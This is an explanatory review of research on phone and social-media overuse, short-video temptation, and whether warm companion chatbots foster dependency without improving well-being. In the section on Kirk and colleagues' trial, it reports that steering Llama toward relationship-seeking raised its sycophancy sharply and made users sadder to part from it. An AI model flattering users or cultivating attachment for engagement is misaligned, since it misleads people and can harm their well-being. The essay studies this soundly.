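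Allcott and colleagues helped people set their limits by asking them in surveys how much they would ideally use each app and then encouraging them to set that amount as the limit. They expect that simply offering the feature would have had a smaller effect. Only 5 percent of the people they first surveyed already used an app to limit their phone use, and they left those people out of the experiment. It is puzzling that so few people look for a remedy if overuse bothers so many. Perhaps the existing tools are too easy to get around, or perhaps the wasted time isn't worth much to most people. The 89 percent measures how many people will accept help when someone walks them through it, and probably far fewer would seek it out.

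Naivety was a smaller problem. The control group, which had neither the bonus nor the limits, underestimated its use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent. The group underestimated its use in every survey, even though the researchers had just reminded people of their recent use and offered a small reward for accuracy. In the researchers' model, people foresee about three-quarters of the temptation they will face.

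### From 16 percent to 31 percent

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use, about twice the effect of the limits. The estimate comes from a model in which temptation (γ) is the extra value people place on an hour of use in the moment but not when they plan ahead. In the simplest version of the model, people ignore habit formation when they choose how much to use, which is close to how participants behaved during the notice period.

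The first step is to put temptation in dollars. The bonus acted as a price of $2.50 an hour and reduced use by 55.9 minutes a day, so each dollar of price takes off about 22.4 minutes. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks. If they removed temptation and did nothing else, then

γ = 24.3 / 22.4 ≈ $1.09 an hour

A charge of $1.09 an hour would thus bring people down to the amount they would choose in advance.

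The next step adds the habit. The fading of the bonus effect, from 55.9 minutes to 19.2 and then 12.3, shows how much of the habit stock survives from one three-week period to the next:

ρ = 12.3/19.2 − 19.2/55.9 ≈ 0.30

The ratio 19.2/55.9 is also the 0.34 minutes by which a minute less now reduces use in the next period. If use stays a minute a day lower for good, these effects build up, and the weaker habit eventually takes off another 0.34/(1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.49 minutes. That further drop weakens the habit again, and so on. The total reduction is 1/(1 − 0.49), or about 1.96 minutes for every minute at the start. Removing temptation therefore lowers use by

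24.3 × 1.96 ≈ 48 minutes a day

which is 31 percent of 153.

Nobody observed this doubling. If the model were right, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, reaching about 41 minutes a day by the last three weeks of the study. Instead, it had fallen to 19 minutes by the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that people's motivation faded, or that habits respond differently to limits than to money. The estimate could also be too low, because people who kept overriding their limits were still giving in to some temptation, and most of the researchers' alternative calculations give higher figures. The 16 percent is much better supported than the 31 percent, which is a reasonable guess at what would happen in the long run if the habit worked as the model assumes.

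Participants also varied widely around the average. In a 2026 review of the experiment, Allcott and colleagues report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 60 minutes for 32 percent. For 13 percent of participants, they add more than 100 minutes. The researchers inferred this spread from how strict each person's limits were, so someone who overused their phone without realizing it and set no limits would appear to have no problem.

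These figures all come from American adults with Android phones in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic. Most participants said the pandemic had increased their phone use, though they described similar feelings about their use in 2019. They were younger, better educated and more often female than the US population, and weighting the results to match it raises the estimated effect of self-control problems. TikTok was not among the six apps, and short videos have since spread to most of those six.

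### What overuse costs

Overuse can be common without costing people much. The first minute beyond what a person planned is worth almost as much to them as whatever else they would have done, and only the last minutes are worth less by the full $1.09 an hour, so the average shortfall is half that. Over 24.3 minutes a day, it adds up to about 22 cents, or $4.62 in three weeks. This is close to the $4.20 that people gave up to keep their limits, which is reassuring because the calculation didn't use those choices.

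Across 254 million American social media users, the loss is about $20.3 billion a year. But Allcott and colleagues cite estimates that Americans get between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year from a single platform, beyond anything they pay. By these estimates, the loss from temptation is only a modest part of the value people get from social media. The calculation leaves out effects on other people and any lasting harm or benefit from the habit, which the experiment was too short to measure.

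The participants' own reports also suggest modest effects. The bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, perhaps a quarter to two-fifths of the effect of psychological programs such as self-help or group training. The limits raised it by 0.04, which could be due to chance. The gains came mainly from better concentration and less distraction, and neither treatment detectably changed happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. However, both groups reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone for longer than they intended.

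### What the temptation might be

Becker and Murphy's theory is the special case of this model in which γ and α are both zero. The experiment is strong evidence that neither is zero for the average participant. The results support Becker and Murphy's claim that use is habit-forming, since past use clearly affected present use. But they contradict the claim that people manage the habit according to a consistent plan. Without that claim, we can't infer that an hour someone spends on an app must have been worth spending.

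The experiment does not identify why people depart from their plans. The quantity γ measures the size of the temptation in dollars, whatever its cause. That cause could be present bias, a burst of "wanting" set off by a notification, or the reflex of opening an app without thinking.

People went on using the apps less for at least six weeks after the bonus ended. This is only weak evidence that most people's use depends on a habit stock that rebuilds gradually. If sensitization were driving their use, three weeks of lower use should have done little to weaken the pull. However, the bonus group never gave up the apps, so its members still met the usual cues, and the average could hide a small sensitized minority. The researchers also did not ask people how much they enjoyed each session, so they could not compare "wanting" with "liking".

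### Short videos and temptations that last minutes

The length of a temptation might also help show whether users foresee their habits and keep to their plans. Bao (2025) studied this in *Just One More Clip*, using purchase records from an American platform for short dramas. The series had 80 episodes of about a minute each, and viewers paid with tokens after some free episodes. The smallest package cost $4.99 and unlocked about 8 episodes, while the largest cost $29.99 and unlocked about 82. Someone who bought the smallest package six times would therefore spend about as much as the largest package cost, but unlock only about 48 episodes.

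Bao took the size of the package as a sign of how much a viewer meant to watch. By this measure, paying viewers intended to watch 28 minutes and watched 51, or 82 percent more. That figure may be too high, because a cautious viewer might also start small to find out whether the series is any good. In slides also titled *Just One More Clip*, Bao (2026) checked this by calculating what viewers would have saved by buying the $9.99 package instead of their first small one at different points in the series. Between episodes 10 and 20, the switch would have cost them $1.72 on average, so caution made sense. Between episodes 60 and 70, it would have saved them $2.62, and by then they had little left to learn about the series.

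Bao attributes this to temptation that outlasts each video. Suppose each minute of watching is worth 1 less to a viewer than going to bed, but temptation adds 3 to each of the next five minutes (the numbers are invented). A one-minute video seems worth −1 + 3 = 2, so the viewer watches it. When it ends, the temptation applies to the next five minutes, so another one-minute video also seems worth 2. A 20-minute video would seem worth −20 + 15 = −5, and the viewer would go to bed. Short videos can therefore keep people watching for a length of time they would have refused as a single video.

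In the 2025 version of the study, the temptation lasted 6.6 minutes on average. A newer abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026), gives 11.2 minutes. Temptation that lasts for minutes resembles the bursts of "wanting" that Robinson and Berridge describe, but present bias would look the same if "the present" were very short, and Bao leaves the interpretation open. The study was not an experiment. Its model also treats viewers as entirely naive, whereas the phone users in 2020 foresaw most of their temptation.

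Two experiments on short video are registered but still listed as in development. *Managing Digital Addiction* (2025) is a trial on Douyin, and *Self-control and Uninstallment* would test alarms that appear after a set time with 10 million users of a Chinese video platform. Allcott and colleagues are analyzing the random delays in their own experiment. If even a two-minute wait stops many people from overriding a limit, that would be more direct evidence that the temptation is brief.

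### No such experiment on chatbots

No published experiment seems to have measured what chatbot users would pay for limits they chose themselves, or told users in advance that they would be paid to use a chatbot less. The nearest test of habit is *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), in which researchers randomly assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, 22 percent of the chatbot group said they had kept using the chatbot at all, while 62 percent of the word-game group said they had kept playing.

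This is decent evidence that three weeks with a companion chatbot does not hook the average person. It is much weaker evidence about people like Nadia, who look for a companion because they are lonely and then choose one that suits them. Of the 14 people who carried on with the chatbot, 6 were still using it at the follow-up, and a sample this small can't show what distinguished them from the rest.

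In *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI* (2026), undergraduate programming students wrote contracts, which nobody enforced, about how they would use generative AI in their coursework. The contracts helped most of them make more deliberate decisions, but some could not keep to theirs, even though they understood how their use conflicted with what they wanted to learn. The researchers concluded that these students may do better not to use the tools at all. They resemble the phone users who predicted their habits correctly but did not act on the prediction, though a deadline also gives a student a strong practical reason to break the contract.

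A French trial, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, will measure how much people must be paid to give up personal use of AI for a week. A user might demand a high price because the AI helps them or because they can't face a week without it. Offering the same people the option to restrict their own use would help to distinguish these reasons. Bao's mechanism is also a reason to vary the length of a session, since a conversation with a chatbot, like a feed of one-minute videos, lets the user decide again every few moments whether to go on.

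## Whether "wanting" grows apart from "liking" in feeds and chatbots

Two studies more recent than the phone experiment tried to measure "wanting" and "liking" separately, and the researchers reached opposite conclusions, both stronger than their measurements support. Kirk and colleagues concluded that the two had diverged in people who spent a month talking to a warm, sociable chatbot. In *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026) concluded that TikTok users do not show the pattern that Robinson and Berridge describe.

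### Making a chatbot warmer by degrees

Kirk and colleagues needed chatbots that differed in how hard they tried to bond with the user and in as little else as possible. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings are open to researchers, and changed its behavior with a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it transforms layer by layer. The researchers trained one more list of numbers, v, on about 16,000 examples that each paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They then added a multiple of v to the activations at a middle layer:

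new activations = old activations + λv

The multiplier λ (lambda) works like a dose. At λ = 1, the model expressed emotions, disclosed things about itself and claimed to have had its own experiences. At λ = 0 it was ordinary Llama, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. The trial also used λ = −0.5 and 0.5.

Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can override them. The researchers simulated users who asked the model partway through a conversation to change its manner, for example to act more like a tool. Models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

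Steering also affected sycophancy, which rose steadily from 37 percent at λ = −1.5 to 89 percent at λ = 1.5. Most scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding hardly changed within the range used in the trial. The warmer models in the trial were therefore probably more flattering too, so the results can't show whether people were responding to the warmth or the flattery.

The 2,028 British adults in the trial matched the census on age, gender and race. Each was to talk to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether they discussed personal and emotional matters or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations (memory made little difference). In a separate trial, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

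### A fading advantage

The measure of "liking" was participants' ratings, from 0 to 100, after each conversation. In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking models (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

Only about half of this change came from people liking the warm models less. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19 points a session, or nearly 4 points. The loss of "liking" was therefore small. The warm models also put people in a slightly better mood than the cold ones, and this benefit shrank over the month too. Participants found the warm and cold models equally helpful throughout.

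For a developer, the size of the initial gap may matter more than why it shrank. Anyone who compared these models in one-off conversations, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4o on users' head-to-head choices, would have overestimated the warm models' lasting advantage almost threefold.

Engagement ratings, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5, while the warmest model put people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models for relationship-seeking, and the median for those released in 2025 was about λ = 0.28, so the upward trend was bringing typical models closer to the level with the largest effects. However, the scores come from a single AI grader that read one reply to each of 100 prompts, so they are a rough guide to how a model behaves over weeks of conversation. The ratings also give developers a reason to stop near the peak, since going further would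 make their models less appealing.

### Sadness, goodbyes and future plans

The main measure of "wanting" was a single statement that participants rated each Friday: "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Users of the relationship-seeking models scored 6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all the models, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones.

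Users of the warm models also felt better understood, by about 10 points, but that feeling weakened over the month while the sadness grew. Kirk and colleagues contrast this pattern with a healthy friendship, in which excitement fades but closeness deepens.

At the end of the trial, participants said how likely they were to seek companionship from an AI in future. After adjusting for their answers before the trial, users of the relationship-seeking models scored about 6 points higher than users of the relationship-avoiding ones. Talking about emotional matters instead of policy raised the score by 7.5 points.

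The researchers also used a measure that did not rely on self-report. They told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the model and finishing immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time, and 44 percent chose to do it. They had reported much more sadness than those who left (66 points against 36). But on average, people said goodbye to the warm and cold models at similar rates, partly because many users of the coldest model wanted a last conversation. Almost 16 percent of the people who said goodbye to that model felt more negative about it afterward, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent for the others, so their choice doesn't look much like attachment to a companion.

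### No gain in well-being

Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Both should have improved if people grew attached to the warm models because the models were good for them. The researchers measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the month, and combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of 0.05 standard deviations either way, so the trial rules out all but very small average effects over a month.

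People who discussed their emotions ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations may not have done harm, because compared with people who had only a single session, the policy group had improved by 0.09 standard deviations and the emotional group had barely changed. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who talked about their feelings missed out on a benefit they could have had from a different conversation. That is a reasonable guess, but people were not randomly assigned to have one session or a month of them, so those groups may have differed in other ways.

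### How far the two trends diverged

People were sadder to part from models they also liked more, so the 6-point difference in sadness is not evidence of a split between "wanting" and "liking". The evidence for a split has to come from the trends, in which "liking" for the warm models faded while "wanting" grew.

The trend in sadness is limited evidence of growing "wanting". The difference between warm and cold models grew by about a point a week, an increase that only just reached statistical significance. The overall rise also came mainly from the final week, when the statement about sadness referred to losing the model permanently rather than for a weekend, as it had on the first three Fridays. People can be sadder about a bigger loss without "wanting" the model more.

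Kirk and colleagues also estimated separate trends in "wanting" and "liking" for each participant. They put 23 percent in a group that came to want the AI more while liking it less, and called this a signal of dependency. Adding up the published shares, about 68 percent of participants had rising "wanting" and 41 percent had falling "liking". If the two trends were unrelated, about 28 percent (0.68 × 0.41) would have landed in the dependency group by chance, which is more than the 23 percent observed.

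| Trend over four weeks | Share of participants | Share expected if the trends were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| "Wanting" and "liking" both rose | 45.2% | 40.2% |
| "Wanting" and "liking" both fell | 18.1% | 13.1% |
| "Liking" rose, "wanting" fell | 13.8% | 18.8% |
| "Wanting" rose, "liking" fell | 23.0% | 28.0% |

So "wanting" and "liking" moved together more often than they would have by chance. The classification also depends only on whether each trend points up or down, so someone whose ratings slipped by a point over the month is classified the same as someone who came to dislike the model. The 23 percent figure doesn't show that nearly a quarter of users became dependent in four weeks.

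The comparison between models is better evidence because people were randomly assigned to them. One more person ended up in the dependency group for every 23 who used a warm, relationship-seeking model instead of a cold, relationship-avoiding one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The difference was about 9 points between people who discussed their emotions with a warm model and people who discussed policy with a cold one. Something about the warm models caused more people to end up in the dependency group. But average "liking" fell for the warm models and rose for the cold ones, so more users of the warm models would have ended up in that group even if "wanting" had changed in the same way for everyone.

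The rise in demand for future companionship is the trial's most important result about "wanting". It comes from a randomized comparison, adjusts for people's earlier intentions, and appeared when the warm models had lost most of their advantage in appeal. Kirk and colleagues add that a single session had no detectable effect on intentions a month later, and take this as a sign that repeated exposure matters. That may be so, but people in the month-long trial answered just after their last conversations, and people in the single-session trial answered after weeks without the model. The effect of a month's use might also have faded after a gap that long.

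A stated intention is also closer to ordinary wanting than to the cue-triggered pull that Robinson and Berridge call "wanting". Someone who has learned that an AI can be decent company might sensibly plan to look for that company again. Becker and Murphy's model, which includes reinforcement and tolerance, is also consistent with the whole pattern. The trial shows that a chatbot's manner can change what people say they will seek out later without a matching gain in enjoyment or well-being, but it doesn't show why.

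### Clicking for TikTok

Gunschera and colleagues measured "wanting" by how hard people would work for a reward, much as other researchers measured it in mice by timing them on a runway. In their first experiment, 95 people aged 18 to 27 visited a laboratory twice, about a week apart. They worked for time on TikTok at one visit and time on Netflix at the other.

The work was clicking a mouse. A typical offer might be 4 points for clicking at 70 percent of one's top speed for 14 seconds. Anyone who declined waited for the same 14 seconds and got 1 point. The researchers told participants that the more points they earned, the more of a ten-minute break they could spend on TikTok or Netflix instead of reading magazines, but everyone got the same amount of time on the app. During the break, participants rated how pleasant the app was.

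After 64 such choices, the researchers fitted an equation to each person's decisions:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β_R × R − β_E × E²))

Here R is the number of points on offer and E is the effort required. β_R and β_E measure how strongly points attract the person and effort deters them. α is the person's general readiness to accept, whatever the offer, and the researchers used it as their measure of "wanting". When the points and effort terms cancel out, someone with an α of 1 accepts 73 percent of the time, and someone with an α of 2 accepts 88 percent.

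People were about as willing to work for TikTok as for Netflix. The evidence that there was no difference was weak, since the results were only about three times as likely if there was none as if there was one. There was strong evidence that the gap between "wanting" and "liking" was larger for TikTok than for Netflix, but this was because people enjoyed TikTok less. Incentive sensitization predicts a gap caused by stronger "wanting".

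The second experiment took place online and compared 122 people who agreed with the statement "I feel addicted to TikTok" with 113 who disagreed. Participants worked for ordinary TikTok in one part of the session and for a silent, grayscale version in the other. Those who felt addicted were not clearly more willing to work for TikTok. They enjoyed ordinary TikTok more than the others did, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and their enjoyment dropped more when it was gray and silent. The gap between "wanting" and "liking" was no larger for them than for the others.

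In both experiments, Gunschera and colleagues also gave participants the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, the most widely used questionnaire on the subject. Its scores barely correlated with "wanting" or with the gap between "wanting" and "liking". The researchers concluded that the dopamine-driven process behind drug addiction probably does not underlie problematic use of short-video platforms.

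### A measure that did not move

People enjoyed the gray, silent version of TikTok about one standard deviation less, yet α, the measure of motivation, stayed the same. A measure that doesn't change when the reward becomes so much worse may not detect much else either, including any difference between people who are addicted to TikTok and people who aren't.

The equation might explain this. If TikTok becomes less pleasant, each point brings less enjoyment, which would most naturally show up in β_R, the attraction of the points. α captures whatever makes a person accept offers in general, which could include being cooperative or finding it dull to wait. Declining an offer saved no time, so participants may have found clicking a more interesting way to spend 14 seconds, whatever the prize.

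It is also possible that α does measure "wanting", which did not change while "liking" fell. Robinson and Berridge's theory allows for that. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, the pull of a reward depends on its learned value. Participants saw only a minute and a half of gray TikTok before they started clicking, which may barely change a value learned over years. But then α would have failed to fall both in people who said they were addicted and in people who said they were not, so the result could not be a sign of addiction.

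One way to settle this would be to offer people a reward they plainly don't want, such as five minutes of a blank screen. If α still didn't fall, it would not be measuring how much people want the reward.

Even a sensitive measure would have left gaps. The participants already had TikTok accounts, and nobody had measured their "wanting" before they joined, so the experiments could not detect whether it had grown. Equal "wanting" for TikTok and Netflix could also mean either that neither has sensitized people or that both have. The theory predicts bursts of "wanting" in response to cues, which the researchers acknowledge they did not study. Finally, the results do not rule out a difference in "wanting" of up to 0.4 standard deviations between self-described addicts and other people, which would be worth knowing about.

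The experiments are therefore weak evidence against sensitization. They are better evidence that people can feel addicted to TikTok and still enjoy it, so a survey answer such as "I'm addicted" may not mean that "wanting" has outgrown "liking".

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Kirk and colleagues followed people through their first month with a new chatbot, while Gunschera and colleagues measured established users of a feed only once. In both studies, much of the gap between "wanting" and "liking" came from changes or differences in "liking", which Robinson and Berridge's theory does not set out to explain.

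### Urges, enjoyment and checking

Earlier surveys were more favorable to the theory. Ihssen and Wadsley (2021), in *A reward and incentive-sensitization perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites*, asked 240 young adults, mostly students, how much they enjoyed social media and how strongly they felt urges to use it. They then compared the answers with three measures of use. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship.

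| Correlation with | Urges ("wanting") | Enjoyment ("liking") |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic use | 0.63 | −0.04 |
| How often people check | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Time spent per day | 0.35 | 0.14 |

Urges and enjoyment were only weakly correlated (0.22). Among people with similar urges, enjoyment was only weakly related to how often they checked.

The top row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the questions about problematic use came from the psychiatric criteria for drug addiction, which include craving. A person who reports strong urges is bound to score higher on a scale that partly asks about them. The row on checking avoids most of this overlap and is still striking. But people may judge how strong their urges are by how often they catch themselves checking, in which case the checking would explain their answers about urges. Ihssen and Wadsley warn that their data are correlational and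 self-reported. They propose sensitization as one mechanism that may keep compulsive checking going, not as a full explanation.

Wadsley and Ihssen then tried a measure that did not depend on self-report. In *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward* (2022), they showed 411 young adults a picture of a phone displaying the logo of either a social media app or a utility such as Maps or Weather. Participants pressed one key to move toward the picture, which made it grow, and another to move away. In one round they had to approach the social media logos and avoid the utility logos, and in another they did the reverse. People who feel drawn to a logo should be quicker to approach it.

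Social media logos drew people in more than the other logos did, and the people most strongly drawn to them also checked social media more often. But the pull was no stronger in people whose use was more problematic, whereas conscious urges were related to problematic use. Wadsley and Ihssen concluded that an automatic attraction to these logos is common among young adults in general. If so, the attraction can't be what separates people with a problem from those without one. Other experiments have given mixed results. In one that they cite, people with higher Facebook addiction scores were quicker to approach Facebook icons, while in another the same kind of pull was unrelated to failures of self-control.

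Another survey suggests that some heavy users have ordinary reasons for checking. According to *The Predictive Utility of Reward-Based Motives*, the best indicator of excessive checking and problematic use was a strong motive to get social rewards, such as approval and constant connection with other people. A person can want those things on reflection, and can check thirty times a day because that is how often replies arrive.

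### Opening an app without wanting anything

Some psychologists explain frequent use as habit, which involves neither a plan nor the pull toward a reward that comes with "wanting". They define habit more narrowly than economists do, as an action repeated so often in the same circumstances that those circumstances now trigger it automatically. For example, someone who sits down on a bus may open Instagram before thinking about whether they want to see it.

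Anderson and Wood (2021) found that Facebook's 2008 redesign interfered with posting only for frequent, habitual users. They took this as a sign that the new design had disrupted an automatic routine. Someone with strong "wanting" should have pushed past a small obstacle, so the result fits the habit account better, though frequent users also had more to relearn.

Psychologists can also look at whether people respond to rewards. USC Dornsife describes later studies in which the researchers compared how frequent and infrequent posters on Instagram and Facebook responded to other people's reactions and comments. Habitual posters said they cared about those reactions and predicted that they would engage more after a change to the platform. Anderson and Wood (2023) concluded that they nevertheless posted automatically, regardless of their own motivations.

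The habit account would explain why TikTok's users did not work especially hard for it in Gunschera and colleagues' experiments. On this account, people open the app without thinking, so they have no strong desire for it that would show when they decide, offer by offer, whether it is worth the clicks. The experiments could not have detected such a habit either, because the choices were new, deliberate and made away from the settings where people usually open the app, such as the bus. Nor could the chatbot trial, because people talked to the model on a schedule the researchers set.

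If most heavy use is habit in this sense, many people who call themselves addicted are mistaken. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) describes a study of 380 American adults who used Instagram, published by Anderson and Wood the same year. In the study, 18 percent at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2 percent had symptoms that put them at risk. Anderson and Wood suspected that the news media had encouraged the mistake. In three years of American news coverage, they counted 4,383 articles that used the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 that used "social media habit". That comparison probably exaggerates the imbalance, since journalists can describe a habit without using that phrase.

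Their experiment on the "addiction" label is more persuasive. In a further sample of 824 Instagram users, they prompted some to think of their use as an addiction. Those users felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and the platform more. In Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech*, Anderson argued that people make better choices when they think of their use as a habit. The result is also a reason to be cautious about the surveys on urges, because if a label can change how much control people feel they have, it can probably change how they describe their cravings.

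Sensitization could still be important despite the 2 percent figure, because Robinson and Berridge expect it only in susceptible people, and 2 percent of 100 million users would be 2 million people. The other 98 percent may also use Instagram more than they would like to, since habit can lead people to waste time just as craving can. The symptom scale may also fail to identify sensitized people. It covers experiences such as withdrawal and conflict, and the Bergen scale, which covers similar experiences, did not predict "wanting" in the TikTok experiments.

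Habit and "wanting" should lead to different behavior when an app becomes slightly harder to use. If a person uses the app out of habit, moving it to another screen or signing out should cut use substantially, and the person should hardly miss it. If the person "wants" it, they should find the app and sign back in, perhaps with some irritation. Many people probably have some of both. In *The psychophysiology of Instagram*, Wadsley and Ihssen report that short bouts of Instagram use produced pleasant arousal and that stopping produced unpleasant arousal, so people were not indifferent to the app. But people also dislike being interrupted during most absorbing activities, such as reading a good novel.

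### What scans of the brain have found

Incentive sensitization is a theory about the brain, so behavioral evidence can support it only indirectly. Neither the chatbot trial nor the TikTok experiments included brain scans. Other researchers have scanned social media and smartphone users, with mixed results.

*A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies* reports some similarities between problematic social media use and drug abuse, including greater activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, in response to social media cues. Incentive sensitization predicts this kind of response, but the review reports that the same regions do not appear consistently across studies, and its conclusions are tentative. *Screens and brains*, by Wolf, Henemann and colleagues, also describes heightened sensitivity to phone-related cues in people with problematic smartphone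 use.

*Social media and smartphone use are associated with blunted striatal reward response* describes brain scans of 29 adolescents playing a gambling game. Those who used social media and their phones more had weaker striatal responses to unexpected wins and losses. This looks more like the weakened reward system that Volkow and Koob describe in drug addiction than like a sensitized one. Robinson and Berridge could answer that the game contained no social media cues, so it tested the wrong response. With only 29 participants, the study is not strong evidence for either view.

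Shannon, Montgomery and colleagues (2026), in *Testing dopaminergic markers of problematic social media use using neuromelanin-sensitive MRI*, came closer to measuring dopamine. Neuromelanin is a dark pigment that builds up in dopamine cells, and its MRI signal is a rough guide to how the dopamine system is working. In 72 young adults, the signal had no significant relationship with scores for problematic use. This counts against a large, general change in the dopamine system. It is much less informative about sensitization, which concerns brief reactions to particular cues that a scan of accumulated pigment cannot detect.

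*Beyond problematic social media use and the brain* describes scans that show activity in reward regions when people give or receive "likes". These scans are weaker evidence than headlines about dopamine imply, because reward regions also respond to food, money and praise in people who have no trouble with any of them. As with the scans of gamblers, any difference between heavy and light users may have existed before the heavy use began.

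The evidence about behavior is more developed than the evidence about the brain. A warmer chatbot can leave people sadder at parting and more interested in future AI companionship even as its extra appeal fades, and frequent checking of social media correlates much more strongly with urges than with enjoyment. But no scan described here shows that using a feed or a chatbot made anyone's dopamine system more responsive to the product's cues. Gunschera and colleagues recommend PET scans or drugs that alter dopamine as more direct tests.

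## Whether regular chatbot use leaves people better off

Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm chatbot did people no more good than a month with a cold one. But everyone in that comparison talked to a chatbot, so it could not show how they would have fared without one. Other researchers have asked people to start or stop using a chatbot and compared them with people who carried on as before or did something else.

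### A personal conversation every day

The largest of these trials took place in France in early 2026. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a panel of adults to have at least one conversation a day about their personal life with an AI tool of their choice, for 28 days. They could talk about their feelings, worries or day for as long as they liked. The other half went on using AI as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, put the number of participants at 12,365.

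By the end of the study, the people who had daily conversations were lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and they ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov adds that they saw less of friends and family. Yet they found the conversations pleasant and, on average, rated them higher than the control group rated its own.

According to its registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, the trial could reliably detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations if 8,000 people finished. Paying people to use their phones less improved well-being by more than that, 0.09 standard deviations. Since all of the reported outcomes got worse, the harm is probably real, but it may be slight, since a trial this large can detect very small effects.

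A conversation of a few minutes is too short to crowd out dinner with a friend, so something else must explain the result. Before the trial, Fréget and colleagues suggested in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026) that daily talk about personal matters might encourage people to brood on their problems. An AI that takes the user's side in a quarrel might also harden a grievance that a friend would have helped to settle. Both explanations are plausible, but the first would also apply to keeping a diary. The control group's only daily task was to note whether they had discussed anything personal with an AI, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of thinking about one's life every day.

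### A diary, a stranger and a chatbot called Sam

A smaller trial did include a diary group. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know, some chatted with Sam, a chatbot the researchers had built to be an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote one sentence in a diary.

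Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam, but it reduced loneliness no more than the journal did. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to express empathy in return to a person. Li thinks looking after someone else may help relieve loneliness, and a chatbot doesn't need looking after.

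This trial found no sign that a chatbot makes people lonelier than a diary does, but it was too small to rule out a modest harm. With the usual statistical standards, the smallest difference that a simple comparison of two equal groups can reliably detect, in standard deviations, is about

2.8 × √(2/n)

where n is the number of people in each group. For the French trial, with 4,000 in each group, this gives the 0.06 in the registration. For Li's, with about 99 in each group, it gives 0.40. A harm several times larger than the smallest one the French trial could detect might therefore have escaped notice.

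Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 participants use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, by text or with one of two voices, to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Neither the format nor the topic had a significant effect on outcomes such as loneliness. With roughly 327 people per topic, the formula gives 0.22, so this trial could have missed a small effect too. It had no group that stayed away from chatbots, so it could not test whether using one at all makes people lonelier.

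### Relief that comes after each conversation

The most favorable results come from experiments that measured loneliness just before and after a conversation. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people spend 15 minutes on one of several activities and rate how lonely they felt at that moment.

| Activity for 15 minutes | Loneliness before (0–100) | Loneliness after (0–100) |
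|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Texting with another person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing, alone | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot helped about as much as the person did (0.25 and 0.24 standard deviations), and the change after YouTube could be due to chance. The chatbot group had only 54 people because about half of all participants were excluded for failing a confusingly worded comprehension check, but the results held when the researchers included them. In a second experiment, people talked to a chatbot every day for a week, and it consistently reduced their loneliness.

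These results are compatible with the French ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, someone's loneliness score is 40 each evening before they open the app and 33 when they close it. Over a month they call their friends a little less, and their score before opening the app rises from 40 to 42. Measurements before and after each conversation would show a benefit of 7 points every day, while a survey at the start and end of the month would show a harm of 2 points.

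The French *Questionnaire* measured how lonely people had felt over the past two weeks. In principle, that includes both the good half hour after a conversation and the rest of the day. This makes it more useful than De Freitas and colleagues' measure for judging whether people are better off, though theirs is more useful for explaining why people come back.

The design of the product may also matter. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a semester-long randomized trial of an AI program meant to support students' mental health. Loneliness fell in both groups, and slightly faster among students who had the program, with a standardized effect of −0.03. This tiny benefit came from a tool with a narrower purpose than the general chatbots most people in France would have used.

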